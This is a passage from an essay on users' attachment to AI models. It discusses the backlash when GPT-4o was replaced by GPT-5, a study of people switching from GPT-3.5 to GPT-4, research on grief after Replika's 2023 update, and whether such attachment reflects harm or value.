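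The researchers then looked at 246 people who moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 when the site added it. Their phrasing had become very uniform by their last few conversations with GPT-3.5. It changed significantly in their first few conversations with GPT-4, by about as much as a new user's phrasing varies at the start. They seem to have started experimenting again because the model was new.

This result is weaker evidence about GPT-4o than it appears. The 246 people chose to switch and could switch back, and the study measured their wording rather than their satisfaction. It also had no comparison group that stayed with GPT-3.5. Conversations close together in time tend to resemble each other, so some of the change might have appeared even without a new model.

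Still, habits could explain part of the August backlash. If a user had spent a year learning how to get good replies from GPT-4o, some of those methods would no longer work, and GPT-5 would seem worse to them than to a newcomer. This loss should fade as people learn the new model. But subscribers who returned to GPT-4o had less reason to adapt, so they may have faced the same adjustment again in February. OpenAI could have tested this explanation by giving some new users GPT-4o and others GPT-5 without naming either model. If the newcomers liked both equally, habits would be a more likely cause of the complaints.

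### The Replika change of 2023

An earlier change to Replika, an AI companion app, shows that people can mourn a companion even when its name and appearance stay the same. On February 3, 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could see sexual content. Replika responded by removing erotic role-play for all users. Companions that used to join in now answered, "let's change the subject." On March 24, the company let people who had signed up before February restore the old behavior.

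In *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) treated the update as a natural experiment. They compared posts in Replika's online community before and after the update and found that it had triggered mourning and worse mental health. Earlier studies had also found distress among users of AI companions, but people who are already unhappy may be more likely to seek a companion. In this case, the regulator's order determined the timing, and the users were largely the same people before and after.

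They attribute this to identity discontinuity, the sense that a companion is no longer the same individual. In their view, people recognize someone mainly by deep traits such as personality and morality, so a partner who suddenly turns cold can seem like someone else. They expected the same reaction to any update that harmed the relationship, even one that added a feature.

Replika may have made its change mainly with filters, which it seems to have adjusted several times. If so, its users grieved over a change in the deployment setting, and grief at the loss of GPT-4o is not in itself evidence that the weights mattered most to users. But the cases differ in an important way, because Replika removed one specific, intimate behavior that many users had paid for, while OpenAI replaced a general assistant. The evidence on Replika's update also comes from online posts, and distressed people may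 post more than usual after a change.

### Harm or value

Users' attachment to GPT-4o can be read as a sign that the model harmed people by making them dependent. An interviewee in *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026) recalled everyone's shock when GPT-4o disappeared in August, and named her own emotional dependence on ChatGPT as her biggest concern. OpenAI listed reduced unhealthy emotional reliance among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o. Keeman and Keeman's results add to this concern, because GPT-4o, which people turned to for comfort, was the worst of the three models at noticing a crisis. Naito argues that attachment also makes later safety changes harder, since users experience them as the loss of a companion.

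The other reading is that GPT-4o gave people something valuable that GPT-5 did not. Many complaints had nothing to do with companionship, such as those from people who depended on GPT-4o for creative work. OpenAI accepted part of this view when it restored the model and changed the style of its successors, and the milder reaction to GPT-5.1 on Reddit suggests that the changes helped. Dependence can also be reasonable. A person who relies on a patient listener during a depression may be worse off without one, even if a human listener would be better.

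The two readings can both be true, even of the same person. We can't tell from grief alone which applies, because people may grieve a relationship whether or not it was good for them. Their distress may also be partly hidden. *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human-Robot Dyads* (2026) points out that others rarely recognize grief for an AI as legitimate, which discourages people from expressing it. People would then show their attachment less in ordinary life and more in communities where they expect sympathy.

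To learn which reading fits more people, researchers would have to follow users for months, starting before the removal, and measure their sleep, mood and contact with others. It would suggest GPT-4o had been harming people if they recovered and ended up better off than before, and that they had lost something of value if they stayed worse off than similar people who had kept the model. In 2026, researchers had two weeks between the announcement and the removal to take the first measurements.
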